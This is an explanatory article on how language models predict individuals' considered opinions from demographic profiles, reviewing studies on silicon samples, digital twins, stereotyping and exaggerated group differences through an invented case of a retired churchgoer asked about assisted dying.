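# Demographic stereotypes in language models' predictions of what a person would think on reflection

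## What is being predicted, and two ways to be right without modelling the person

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions in the voice of a person the user describes. Researchers and market-research firms use this ability to predict opinions. They give the model a short description of someone, ask it a survey question, and treat the reply as an estimate of what that person would say. A more ambitious use is to predict the person's considered opinion, the one they would reach after learning more and thinking it through. The description often includes little beyond age, sex, religion, region and schooling. With so little information, a model may return only the average opinion of people who fit the description, or a caricature of that average. People disagree about whether such a reply counts as a prediction about the person at all.

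### First answers and reflective views

Suppose Ruth, a retired school cook, is 74, lives in a farming county, left school at sixteen and goes to church most Sundays. On a Friday evening, a polling firm calls to ask her whether the law should let a doctor give a life-ending drug to a terminally ill adult who requests it. Ruth says no. She then spends the weekend in a hotel with a few dozen other people, reading a balanced briefing, questioning doctors and arguing over meals. On Sunday night, the firm asks her again. Her Sunday answer, unlike Friday's ordinary survey answer, is about as close as anyone can get to observing her reflective view, meaning what she would think after more information, argument and thought.

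Ruth's answer on Friday is less stable than it looks. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) recounts that in 1992 the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman modelled a survey answer as an average over whatever considerations come to mind when the question is asked. If the firm had rung Ruth on the evening after a funeral, she would have drawn on different considerations. Psychological testing has an older way of writing the same idea, X = T + E, in which the observed answer X is the sum of a true score T and an error E. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 adults questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and repeated them two weeks later. People matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, even without a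 weekend of argument in between.

T is roughly the average of the answers Ruth would give if the firm kept phoning her and she never thought about the question any further. This can differ from her reflective view, because someone can answer no fifty times in a row for a reason they would reject after an hour's reading.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduces the distinction with a story about two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, since he would have picked it had he known. Missing facts are only one source of such gaps. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three ways a person's view can change: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge.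 Ruth, for example, might learn how often doctors misjudge the time a patient has left, hear a new argument, or notice that her Friday "no" came in good part from irritation with the caller.

Another choice is how far to carry the process. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated view to the present person, and "spread" for cases where the outcome becomes unpredictable. Ruth's view on Sunday is a short distance from her view on Friday. Her view after ten years of moral philosophy would be much further away, and there may be several conflicting views she could reach.

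### Why anyone wants the prediction

One reason to make such predictions comes from AI design. A system that does exactly what people ask will hand Fred the empty box he asked for, so some proposals aim AI at what people would endorse on reflection. The most ambitious is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which a very powerful AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, so far as those extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital presents it as a poor choice for a first attempt, better suited to builders who are already confident they can align an AI with a very complicated target. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has proposed a nearer-term scheme in which language models simulate a public deliberation. Both schemes have to predict what people would conclude, because people haven't done the reflecting.

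The other reason predates AI. When a hospital asks a daughter whether her unconscious father would want a ventilator, she is supposed to give his view rather than her own, even though he may never have stated one. If nobody can find the daughter, the doctors may have little more to go on than his age, religion and medical chart. In many of the experiments, a model gets similar information.

### Persona prompts, silicon samples and digital twins

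A persona prompt instructs a model to answer as a described person. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) divides it into a description of the person or group, a stimulus such as a short scenario, and the questions. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), the prompt opens "You are roleplaying as the following person", lists attributes such as gender, age, education and household income, and tells the model not to hedge or speak in generalities. The researchers could add the participant's earlier answers where they had them. Without those answers, the description fits thousands of people, and the model has to fill in the rest of the person.

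Doing this for every respondent in a survey produces a silicon sample, a set of survey answers that a model generates from many people's profiles. The term comes from *Out of One, Many* (2022), in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues wrote first-person backstories for thousands of real participants in American surveys and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer in their place. In the usual procedure, described in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the researcher treats each reply as one random draw from the answers that people with that profile give, then combines the replies into an estimate for the population. The method was built for groups, and Argyle and colleagues wrote that their idea "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual".

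A digital twin is supposed to do this. It is built from one person's real responses and, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines it, is meant to answer new questions as that person would. Many twins use the dataset from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), for which 2,058 Americans each answered 500 questions, taking 2.42 hours on average. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) put each person's answers, about 128,000 characters, in the model's prompt. A twin of Ruth made this way would have her personality scores and her choices in economic games, but it might have nothing about how she thinks about dying.

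### What counts as demographic

A demographic profile is a short list of group attributes such as age, sex, education, region and religion. Many studies also count political party and ideology as demographic. The "demographics only" condition in Peng and colleagues has 14 items, including both. Park and colleagues use age, gender, race, ideology and party for the demographic predictions in their test of stereotyping. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* lists political affiliation under "demographic attributes". Other studies use a narrower definition that leaves these out. A profile in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gives one or two of gender, age, race and education. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) used age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status.

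The difference matters because party and ideology are attitudes. A model told that Ruth calls herself very conservative has been given one of her views, and with it part of her answer on assisted dying. Such information can account for much of a prediction's accuracy. Suchecki and Florès cite a study of the 2024 American election in which attitudes such as party and ideology improved the simulated votes more than anything else in the persona. The backstories in Argyle and colleagues' voting study also included party and ideology. In each of three presidential elections, GPT-3's prediction matched the respondent's reported vote 97% of the time among strong partisans and between 53% and 62% of the time among independents. Independents are hard for anyone to predict, as Argyle and colleagues point out, so the gap does not measure the value of the party label alone. But a good score for a "demographic"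 prompt may owe more to party than to age or schooling.

Religion is a borderline case. Surveys record it alongside age and sex, yet on assisted dying weekly churchgoing comes close to being an opinion.

### Three predictions about Ruth

Suppose that on Saturday morning three people try to predict what Ruth will say on Sunday night. An analyst at the polling firm has only her profile. He believes that seven in ten people like her will oppose assisted dying after a weekend like this one (the figure, like Ruth, is invented), so he predicts no. The interviewer who phoned her on Friday knows that she said no then, and predicts the same answer because most people do not change their minds in two days.

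Ruth's daughter knows why Ruth said it. Ruth nursed her husband through the last year of motor neurone disease. In the spring he begged her to help him die. By the summer a hospice nurse had got the pain under control, he had stopped asking, and he told Ruth that he had mostly wanted to stop being a burden to her. Ruth thinks that a request to die can come from the fear of being a burden, and that a stranger filling in a form would never notice. Her view has little to do with church teaching. The daughter has also seen the weekend's programme, which includes a palliative-care doctor who will argue that assessors often miss this kind of pressure, so she predicts no.

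On Sunday Ruth says no. All three were right, and only the daughter's prediction had anything to do with how Ruth got there.

In a different version of the programme, the doctor presents convincing evidence that a waiting period and two separate interviews catch nearly every case like that of Ruth's husband. The daughter predicts that Ruth will change her answer to yes. The analyst and the interviewer still predict no, because nothing they know about Ruth is relevant to the new evidence. Ruth's neighbour Joan has the same profile and gave the same answer on Friday, but her reason is that only God may end a life, so the same evidence should not change her answer. The daughter's method gives different predictions for the two women, but the analyst and the interviewer have no grounds for telling them apart.

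The daughter can know Ruth's reasons and still predict wrongly, because Ruth might hold on to "no" out of stubbornness, or change her mind because a man at her table reminds her of her brother. The analyst can be right without knowing those reasons. If seventy of a hundred people with Ruth's profile say no on Sunday, he is right about all seventy by predicting "no" for everyone, without distinguishing between them. He is wrong only about the thirty who say yes, so anyone who checked his predictions only for people who said no would find no mistakes.

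*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much the analyst's and the interviewer's kinds of knowledge help a model predict whether a person would agree with a proposition. It did not test the daughter's kind of knowledge. On religious topics, a model given no information scored 50.0, which is chance. Demographics raised the score to 63.1, the person's other known beliefs to 62.3, and the two together to 65.7. The small gain from combining them suggests that they carry much of the same information.

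### Two shortcuts

A language model can use the analyst's method for Ruth, but for a famous author it can rely on recall instead. A model doesn't need to work out what the philosopher Peter Singer thinks about assisted dying, because he has published on the subject for decades and the training text almost certainly includes both his arguments and other people's summaries of them. A correct answer may show only that the model has retained his conclusion.

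A model can retain a person's conclusions without copying their sentences. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) trained GPT-3 further on Daniel Dennett's works, then put the same ten questions to the model and to Dennett. Experts on his work picked out his real answers 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and checks of the model's answers found almost no copied wording. But because the questions covered topics close to his books, the test cannot easily distinguish thinking like Dennett from sounding like him.

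Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tried to separate them by testing models on a topic that the author had taken up later. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers, gave models each author's work on earlier topics, and asked for the line of thought the author would follow on the most recent one. Three senior doctoral students then graded a hundred outputs for each set-up. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, they judged 51% to be simple imitation of the earlier papers, 38% to be failed attempts at the author's way of thinking, 9% to be unrelated to the author, and 2% to apply the author's way of thinking successfully. The graders agreed only moderately, and OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the tendency to reuse an author's old methods on a new problem is what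 one would expect from a model that has learned the author's conclusions better than the reasons for them.

Nobody has published anything about Ruth, but the training text includes a lot about retired people, farming counties and churches. Suchecki and Florès found that models given a person's attributes match the typical answer for that profile more closely than they match the person's own answer. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared answers on 15 attitude questions. The attributes included personal values as well as demographics. Answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer for a profile and at 0.28 with the actual person's answer. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 0.55 and 0.26. Real people's answers correlated with the typical answer for their own profile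 at only 0.44, so the models' answers were more typical of the group than those of its members.

| | A published author | An unknown person |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can repeat | Positions in the author's own writing, or in summaries of it | The usual opinion of people with the same profile |
| When that gives the right answer | The author has already dealt with the question and has not changed position | The person happens to agree with the group |
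| When it fails | The question is new, or new evidence would change the author's mind | The person departs from the group, or has unusual reasons for agreeing with it |

Either shortcut can produce a correct answer without modelling how the person reasons. The test questions may also have appeared in the model's training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that researchers seldom check for this. For predicting reflective views, repeating survey data is worse than repeating an author's books, because the books usually record opinions that the author has argued over and revised. Survey data about rural churchgoers consist almost entirely of Friday answers, given before any such argument. Using them to predict Ruth's reflective view assumes both that she resembles her group and that a weekend of argument would not change the group's opinion.

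Zhong and colleagues call this kind of answer stereotyping. They use the word in a statistical sense, taken from the psychologists Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg, to mean applying a group prototype to an individual regardless of the evidence about that individual. The definition does not imply ill will or require the prototype to be false, so the analyst's seven in ten may be exactly right. Zhong and colleagues add that a model can agree closely with a group's average while "every individual" in the group is "wrong in the same direction".

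The word "regardless" is important. With only a profile, the analyst has no evidence about Ruth to disregard, so "no" is his best guess. He starts to stereotype her when he keeps predicting "no" because that is what rural churchgoers say, even after the daughter has told him about the hospice and shown him the revised programme.

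## The case for predicting from demographics

An analyst who knows only Ruth's profile can't make a better guess than the answer people like her usually give. A short proof makes this claim precise and also addresses the common complaint that predictions from profiles vary less than real people's opinions do.

### The best guess from a profile

Write Y for a person's answer, expressed as a number, and X for their profile. The analyst knows X and has to name a guess, g. A common way to score him is by squared error, (Y − g)², which punishes one large miss more than several small ones. Write m for the average answer among people with that profile. Statisticians call m the conditional expectation and write it E[Y|X]. The analyst's miss is the person's distance from the group average plus the group average's distance from his guess:

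Y − g = (Y − m) + (m − g)

Square both sides and average over everyone with the profile. The cross term disappears, because people's distances from their own group's average sum to zero. That leaves

E[(Y − g)² | X] = Var(Y|X) + (m − g)²

The expected squared error of a guess g is Var(Y|X) + (m − g)², where Var(Y|X) is the variance of answers within the group and m is the group's average answer. The guess doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when g = m. So the group average has the lowest expected squared error of any guess based only on the profile.

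The same identity limits how varied the best guesses can be. Put the average answer of the whole population, E[Y], in place of g, and then average over all profiles:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])

The variance of people's answers equals the average variance within groups of people with the same profile plus the variance of the group averages. Since the variance within groups cannot be negative, the variance of the group averages, Var(E[Y|X]), is at most the variance of the answers, Var(Y). The two are equal only if everyone in the same group gives the same answer.

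Suppose half the adults in Ruth's region share her profile and the other half are young, secular graduates. On Sunday night, 70% of Ruth's group and 30% of the graduates would oppose assisted dying. Count a no as 1 and a yes as 0. The best predictions are 0.7 for everyone in Ruth's group and 0.3 for every graduate. These predictions have a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the real answers. The missing 0.21 is disagreement between people who share a profile, which can't be predicted from the profile. The analyst could restore the variety by assigning answers at random in the right proportions, 70 noes to 30 yeses in Ruth's group. His predictions would then look like a real survey, but his expected squared error would double from 0.21 to 0.42.

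Researchers have long complained of under-dispersion, meaning that predictions vary less from person to person than real answers do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists it among the consistent findings about simulated respondents. Under-dispersion alone does not show that a model is predicting badly, because even the best possible predictions vary less than real answers. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, found this pattern in a 2024 European Union survey on attitudes to AI. They trained four conventional statistical models on real respondents' characteristics and answers, then predicted the answers of respondents outside the training set. These models predicted individuals' answers better than any of four language models and got the averages nearly right, yet their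 predictions varied much less than the real answers. Among the language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors for individuals. Others sometimes came closer to the real spread, but a wider spread could come with very inaccurate averages. The statistical models had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from answers to the same questions.

This defence applies only when someone reads the predictions as averages. In a silicon sample, each reply stands for one person's answer, so the replies should vary as much as people's answers do. The proof also doesn't justify predictions that leave out real differences between groups, as a model's would if it predicted 0.5 for everyone in Ruth's region.

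The best prediction also depends on how the polling firm scores it. If the firm counts only right and wrong answers, the best guess for each person is their group's most common answer. That means predicting no for everyone in Ruth's group, which is right 70% of the time, and yes for every graduate. The predictions then show 100% of graduates and 0% of Ruth's group saying yes, when the actual figures are 70% and 30%.

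Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, proves that a language model could reach the minimum error under certain assumptions. As training data grow, the model's expected error approaches the within-group variance plus the square of any bias the model retains. If that bias is close to zero, the model predicts about as well as the true group average would. But the proof assumes that the training data represent the population, and Yang makes a check against real human answers a condition of using the result. The theorem describes what a well-calibrated model would achieve and gives no reason to think that any particular model is well calibrated.

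Yang also excludes new kinds of study with no counterpart in the training data, which is a problem for predicting reflective views. The mathematics stays the same when Y is Ruth's Sunday answer, but m is then the average Sunday answer of people like her, and there is very little text about what retired rural churchgoers conclude after a weekend of balanced argument.

### Algorithmic fidelity

The empirical case began with GPT-3. Argyle and colleagues argued that the model had many biases, each resembling the outlook of a different group of people, whereas most discussions of algorithmic bias at the time treated it as a single lean that engineers should reduce. They also argued that the right description could bring out the right bias. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in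 a range of human groups.

They set four criteria for it:

- Social science Turing test: readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Backward continuity: readers can infer key facts about the described person from the answer.
- Forward continuity: the answer follows naturally from the description in form, tone and content.
- Pattern correspondence: across many answers, ideas, demographics and behaviour go together as they do in human data.

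Argyle and colleagues proposed no numerical pass marks. They asked instead for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups.

Their test of the first two criteria used a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. GPT-3 produced its own lists from the same people's backstories. A panel of 2,873 people, who didn't know which lists were which, judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. They also guessed the list writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

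Voting was a harder test because GPT-3 had learned from internet text, whose writers are not representative of American voters. Argyle and colleagues corrected for this by taking their backstories from the American National Election Studies, a survey with a nationally representative sample. Each backstory listed up to ten facts about a person, including race, gender, age, party, ideology and church attendance, and GPT-3 completed a sentence about whom that person had voted for. If GPT-3 has the right voting probabilities for each kind of person, averaging over the survey's mix of people gives the right national result, even if the training text was skewed.

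| Election | Republican share, real respondents | Republican share, GPT-3 | Individual votes that matched | Tetrachoric correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 0.94 |

The tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely two either-or measures would correlate if each reflected an underlying continuous scale. It helps guard against mistaking a high match rate for skill when most of a group votes the same way. GPT-3 matched 97% of Black respondents' votes in 2012, but Black Americans voted overwhelmingly for Barack Obama, so a program that always answered "Obama" would have scored about as well. The correlation for that group was lower, at 0.71. Among independents in 2020 it was 0.02, close to zero. The 2020 result for the whole sample is still impressive, because GPT-3's training text ended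 in 2019, before the election.

In a last test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 survey and asked it for the answer to a twelfth. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers was related, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. The values for GPT-3 and for real people differed by 0.026 on average. Answers that were only weakly related among real people were also weakly related in GPT-3's output.

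Besides demographics such as age and race, the voting backstories included party, ideology, interest in politics and, for the first two elections, feelings about the American flag. The matches in the table therefore do not show how well age, race and church attendance alone would predict a vote.

Argyle and colleagues needed a real person's record for every simulated one. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, used only the overall distribution of eight attributes in the 2020 election survey, such as the share of men or of Democrats, and built imaginary respondents by drawing each attribute separately. GPT-3.5 supplied a vote for each of 5,441 such people, for about 70 cents. Joe Biden's share averaged 57.4% over ten runs, against 58.9% among the real respondents. This was closer than the 55.6% from a silicon sample that used the real respondents' own profiles. About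 200 imaginary respondents were enough for a stable result, while a run with 108 gave the wrong winner.

Sun and colleagues tried ten more questions, but the simulated answers matched the real distribution only on income inequality. Ninety percent of the simulated respondents said that growing racial diversity makes the United States a better place to live, compared with 54% of real white respondents and 55% of real Black respondents. Sun and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model to give inoffensive answers on sensitive subjects, and that this training outweighed the profile.

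### When a profile helps

In results like these, the method works on some questions and fails on others. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in these successes and failures. They used two American and two German surveys and six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. From each survey they chose 20 questions to predict, ten on which people were most divided and ten on which they mostly agreed. They gave each persona five attributes and measured how closely the distribution of simulated answers matched that of real ones.

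Personas worked better on the divisive questions. Without a persona, the models did better where people mostly agreed. Fröhling and colleagues had expected this. A model with no persona tends to give something like the majority view, which is nearly right when almost everyone holds it. On a divisive question, an accurate prediction requires information about who is answering.

They also compared ways of choosing the five attributes. The simplest method worked best, which was to take the five survey answers that correlated most strongly with the answer to be predicted. Asking the language model to choose gave worse results, and the choice often changed from one run to the next. This suggests that a profile helps a language model for much the same reason it helps an ordinary regression. It also means that finding the best profile requires existing survey data on the same question or a similar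 one.

The study is weaker evidence for predicting from demographics than it looks, because the attributes could be almost any other answer in the survey. In the German General Social Survey, 52 of the 582 questions were socio-demographic and 224 asked about attitudes, so the five best predictors of an opinion may often have been other opinions. Fröhling and colleagues did not examine which attributes each method picked.

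*LLM-as-a-Demographic* considered only gender, age, race and education. It tested how well models predict people's ratings, on five-point scales, of how intimate a tweet is, how offensive a Reddit comment is and how polite a work email is. The data contained 43,402 judgments from 971 people. For each text, the researchers compared a model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings that members of a group gave, once with the group's profile in the prompt and once without. They scored the similarity from 0 to 1 and measured how much the profile raised or lowered the score.

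Whether the profile helped depended on how the model was trained. Eleven of the 23 models were base models, trained only to continue text. The other twelve were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests, as chatbots do. The profile improved ten of the eleven base models, and the average effect was positive for every group. Among the instruction-tuned models, it helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five.

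Although that average was near zero, the effect differed between groups. For instruction-tuned models, the profile brought predictions closer to the real judgments of white people and men, and moved them further from those of women and of Asian and Black people. Prompting a model to answer as a Black rater lowered the score by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The largest loss was 0.087, for Black women on offensiveness. The benefit of a profile had almost no correlation with model size.

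One problem was that a profile tended to push ratings in the same direction whichever group it named. Women, for instance, rated offensiveness almost the same as everyone else, but the label "woman" raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. On politeness, the upward push happened to help because the models had started too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58. Yet only five of the eleven profiles moved the rating in the direction the group actually differed. A better score after adding a profile therefore does not prove that the model has learned anything about the group.

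The base models still offer some support for predicting from demographics. Their gains for every group suggest that models learn how groups differ from ordinary text, and that later training distorts this knowledge. But the gains were small, averaging 0.014, and each text had only about six ratings in all, so a group's "real" judgment of a text comes from only a few people.

### From the population to the person

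Even predictions that match a population perfectly may not match anyone in it. Sun and colleagues drew each attribute of their imaginary voters separately, so combinations that are rare in life, such as conservative Democrats, appeared as often as they would if the attributes were unrelated. Almost all the simulated Democrats chose Biden and almost all the simulated Republicans chose Trump, more than in the real survey, but the total was still nearly right because the errors cancelled.

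Argyle and colleagues' results also show that a model can get closer to the national total while predicting individual voters less accurately. GPT-3's national total was closest in 2012, when it missed by 1.3 points, and furthest off in 2020, when it missed by 6. But its match with individual voters was worst in 2012 and best in 2020.

Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, traces the problem to two views of a model's answer, either as one draw from the range of answers people give or as a summary of what people in general think, much as a library is. Ong warns that researchers who treat a summary as a person may draw biased conclusions. People with the same profile differ a good deal. Fröhling and colleagues cite earlier work in which such people's answers agreed at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

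A defender of demographic prediction can accept all of this. The group average is the best guess only when you know nothing else about the person, and learning more is a reason to revise it. Insurers, for example, price a new driver's policy from the claims of similar drivers, then adjust the price as the driver builds up a record.

The same reasoning applies to Ruth. The analyst starts with odds of 7 to 3 that she will say no. Then her daughter tells him why Ruth objects and what the doctor in the revised programme will say. Suppose, again with invented figures, that among people like Ruth who have heard that doctor, one in ten of those who still say no had a reason like hers, compared with six in ten of those who say yes. The analyst multiplies 7 by 1 and 3 by 6, which gives odds of 7 to 18, or a 28% chance of a no, so he should now predict yes. If he had ignored the group and started from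 even odds, he would have put the chance of a no at 14%, so the group average still affects his estimate even though his prediction has changed.

This reply justifies starting from the average only if the predictor really does revise its prediction. There is some evidence that demographics remain useful once a model knows more about someone. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, they slightly improved predictions on religious topics even when the model already had the person's other beliefs.

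Survey researchers can apply the same idea to whole populations by having a model predict everyone's answers and correcting the predictions with real interviews. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) estimated the benefit for two large American surveys, using background characteristics that the Census Bureau also collects. With the best language-model predictions, estimates of average answers became 1.2% to 2.8% more efficient, which is equivalent to adding about 12 to 28 interviews to a survey of a thousand people.

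## The case that models recall stereotypes

The group average is the best guess from a profile, but a language model can only make that guess if it has the average right. Critics of silicon samples think it often doesn't. They would accept a prediction of what a typical rural churchgoer would say, but they think models produce a caricature of those answers instead.

In Ruth's region, 70% of people with her profile and 30% of the young graduates would oppose assisted dying after the weekend. A model that predicted 95% and 5% would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Another model might get both percentages right but make the members of each group too alike, by giving every opponent of assisted dying in Ruth's group the same opinions on taxes and veterans' hospitals. A third might have every opponent in her group explain that only God may end a life. A graduate in the city might expect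 to hear that reason, and it is Joan's, but it isn't Ruth's. Each of these three errors misdescribes the group, unlike low variety in a set of averages, which does no harm.

### Groups too far apart

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured how strongly group membership predicts opinions among real people and in models' answers. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Four chat models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3) answered each question in the roles of about a hundred of the survey respondents.

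Their measure, eta-squared (η²), is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. In Ruth's region, the group averages have a variance of 0.04 and the answers have a variance of 0.25, so η² is 0.16, which means that group membership accounts for 16% of the variation in answers.

When Americans were asked whether it is better for everyone if the man works and the woman looks after the home and family, political views explained about 10% of the variation in their answers, compared with 60% to 69% in the models' answers. On confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% in the models' answers. The real figure was low because the share of people with a great deal of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. These are extreme cases. Depending on the model, the model's figure exceeded the real figure by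 a median of 3 to 14 percentage points, excluding one set-up whose output was mostly unusable.

These numbers don't necessarily show exaggeration. An analyst who knows the true averages might predict 0.7 for everyone in Ruth's group and 0.3 for every graduate. His η² would be 100% because his predictions don't vary within a group, but he wouldn't be exaggerating the difference between the groups.

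Comparing the gaps between groups directly doesn't entirely solve this. Chen and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick one answer per person, the median gap between groups was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the world survey. But an analyst who picks each group's most common answer also turns the 40-point gap for Ruth's region into a 100-point gap, which is 2.5 times the real one. The same method can turn 52% and 48% into 100% and 0%. Something like this may have happened on a question about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. Real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while Sonnet's differed by 74.

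Methods that let a model express disagreement within a group give better evidence than single answers. Chen and colleagues also asked for a probability for each possible answer. For Sonnet, the median excess in η² hardly changed in the world survey (0.107 with single answers, 0.103 with probabilities) and rose slightly in the American one. For the larger Llama model, it fell from 0.136 to 0.054 in the world survey, which suggests much of that model's apparent stereotyping came from having to give a single answer.

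*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (November 2026) goes further by separating the gap between groups from the spread within them. The researchers gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. For the two open models, Qwen and Gemma, they read the probability of each answer directly from the model and used those probabilities to draw one answer per person. The resulting gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 1.8 times the real gap. Accurate probabilities would have reproduced the real gap, apart from sampling noise. Between two samples of real people, the gap differed by a factor of at most 1.09.

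| Simulated answers compared with real ones (real = 1) | Qwen, three surveys | Gemma, three surveys | GPT-6.1 Sol, one survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.39–1.84 | 1.56–1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread within a party (standard deviation) | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 2.46–3.18 | 3.21–4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.58–2.36 | 2.04–3.23 | 4.65 |

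The often-quoted result that party explains 2.5 to 7.6 times too much of the variation therefore combines two errors: the predicted gap between parties is too wide, and the spread within each party is too narrow. The gap accounts for most of the problem with Qwen, while both errors matter with Gemma. GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, was the worst on every row, but the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers could not read its probabilities. It also answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent with each other.

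The worst exaggerations involve party or political views, but party is an attitude, and a model could overrate its importance and still be quite accurate about age, sex and schooling. The world survey is a better guide to demographic stereotypes because its profiles contained only age group, sex, education, type of settlement and country. There, η² for Sonnet's single answers was reliably too high in 31 of the 32 combinations of question and group that Chen and colleagues tested.

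Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, tested models' answers about abortion with and without religion, the attribute that matters most for Ruth. They built 395 profiles from the sex, race, education and religion of respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, leaving out party and ideology. They then checked the models' answers for what they call structural consistency. In a real survey, the answers of men of each race combine into the answers of all men, and the total stays the same however much the analyst knows about each respondent. When the profiles left out religion, the most common answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama model was that a woman should always be able to have an abortion, which about half of the real respondents also said. When the profiles included religion, the most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only for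 rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which 23% of the real respondents chose. A third of all the respondents were atheists, agnostics or people of no particular religion, so a shift this large suggests that the models gave the religious labels far too much weight.

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared digital twins with high-quality polls for the Pew Research Center. They concluded that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Their chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

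Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (2026), compared 2,000 American adults with a matched set of simulated ones on questions submitted by outside researchers. The simulation failed to reproduce human answers on non-political subjects as well as political ones, and results varied by both question type and topic. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in the result.

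None of the language models Chen and colleagues tested predicted people's answers better than a simple group average. For comparison, they built a lookup table that predicts the usual answer of people with a given profile, using half the real respondents, and tested it on the other half. In the American survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model tied with it. In the world survey, where many questions had ten possible answers, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models, giving single answers, were right between 17% and 25% of the time. The table had the advantage of being built from answers to the same questions, but it is still a crude version of the analyst's method.

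### Members too alike

Suppose a model is told that Ruth calls herself very conservative, and it predicts conservative answers from her on assisted dying, climate policy, taxes, bank regulation and care for veterans. Each prediction may be reasonable on its own, but few people agree with their side about everything.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue and only the politically engaged hold a consistent set. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* finds the opposite in simulated publics, where opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people.

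Correcting the averages can leave this sameness in place. The researchers adjusted each party's simulated answers to match the real totals for that party, which by construction removes the excess gap between the parties, but the correlations between issues were still clearly wrong. A simulated public can therefore match a poll on every question, even within each party, and still be made up of people whose combinations of opinions are rare in the real public.

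Raising the model's temperature (a setting that makes its choices more random), telling it that real people hold mixed views, and adding a life story all weakened the correlations, but mostly by making each simulated person's answers more random. With Qwen, simulated people who were asked again were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people were over ten days. A simulated survey repeated ten days later would show about twice as much opinion change as a real one.

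That side effect is serious for anyone predicting reflective views. A simulated Ruth could say no on Friday and yes on Sunday without hearing any arguments, and a researcher might mistake the change for the result of deliberation.

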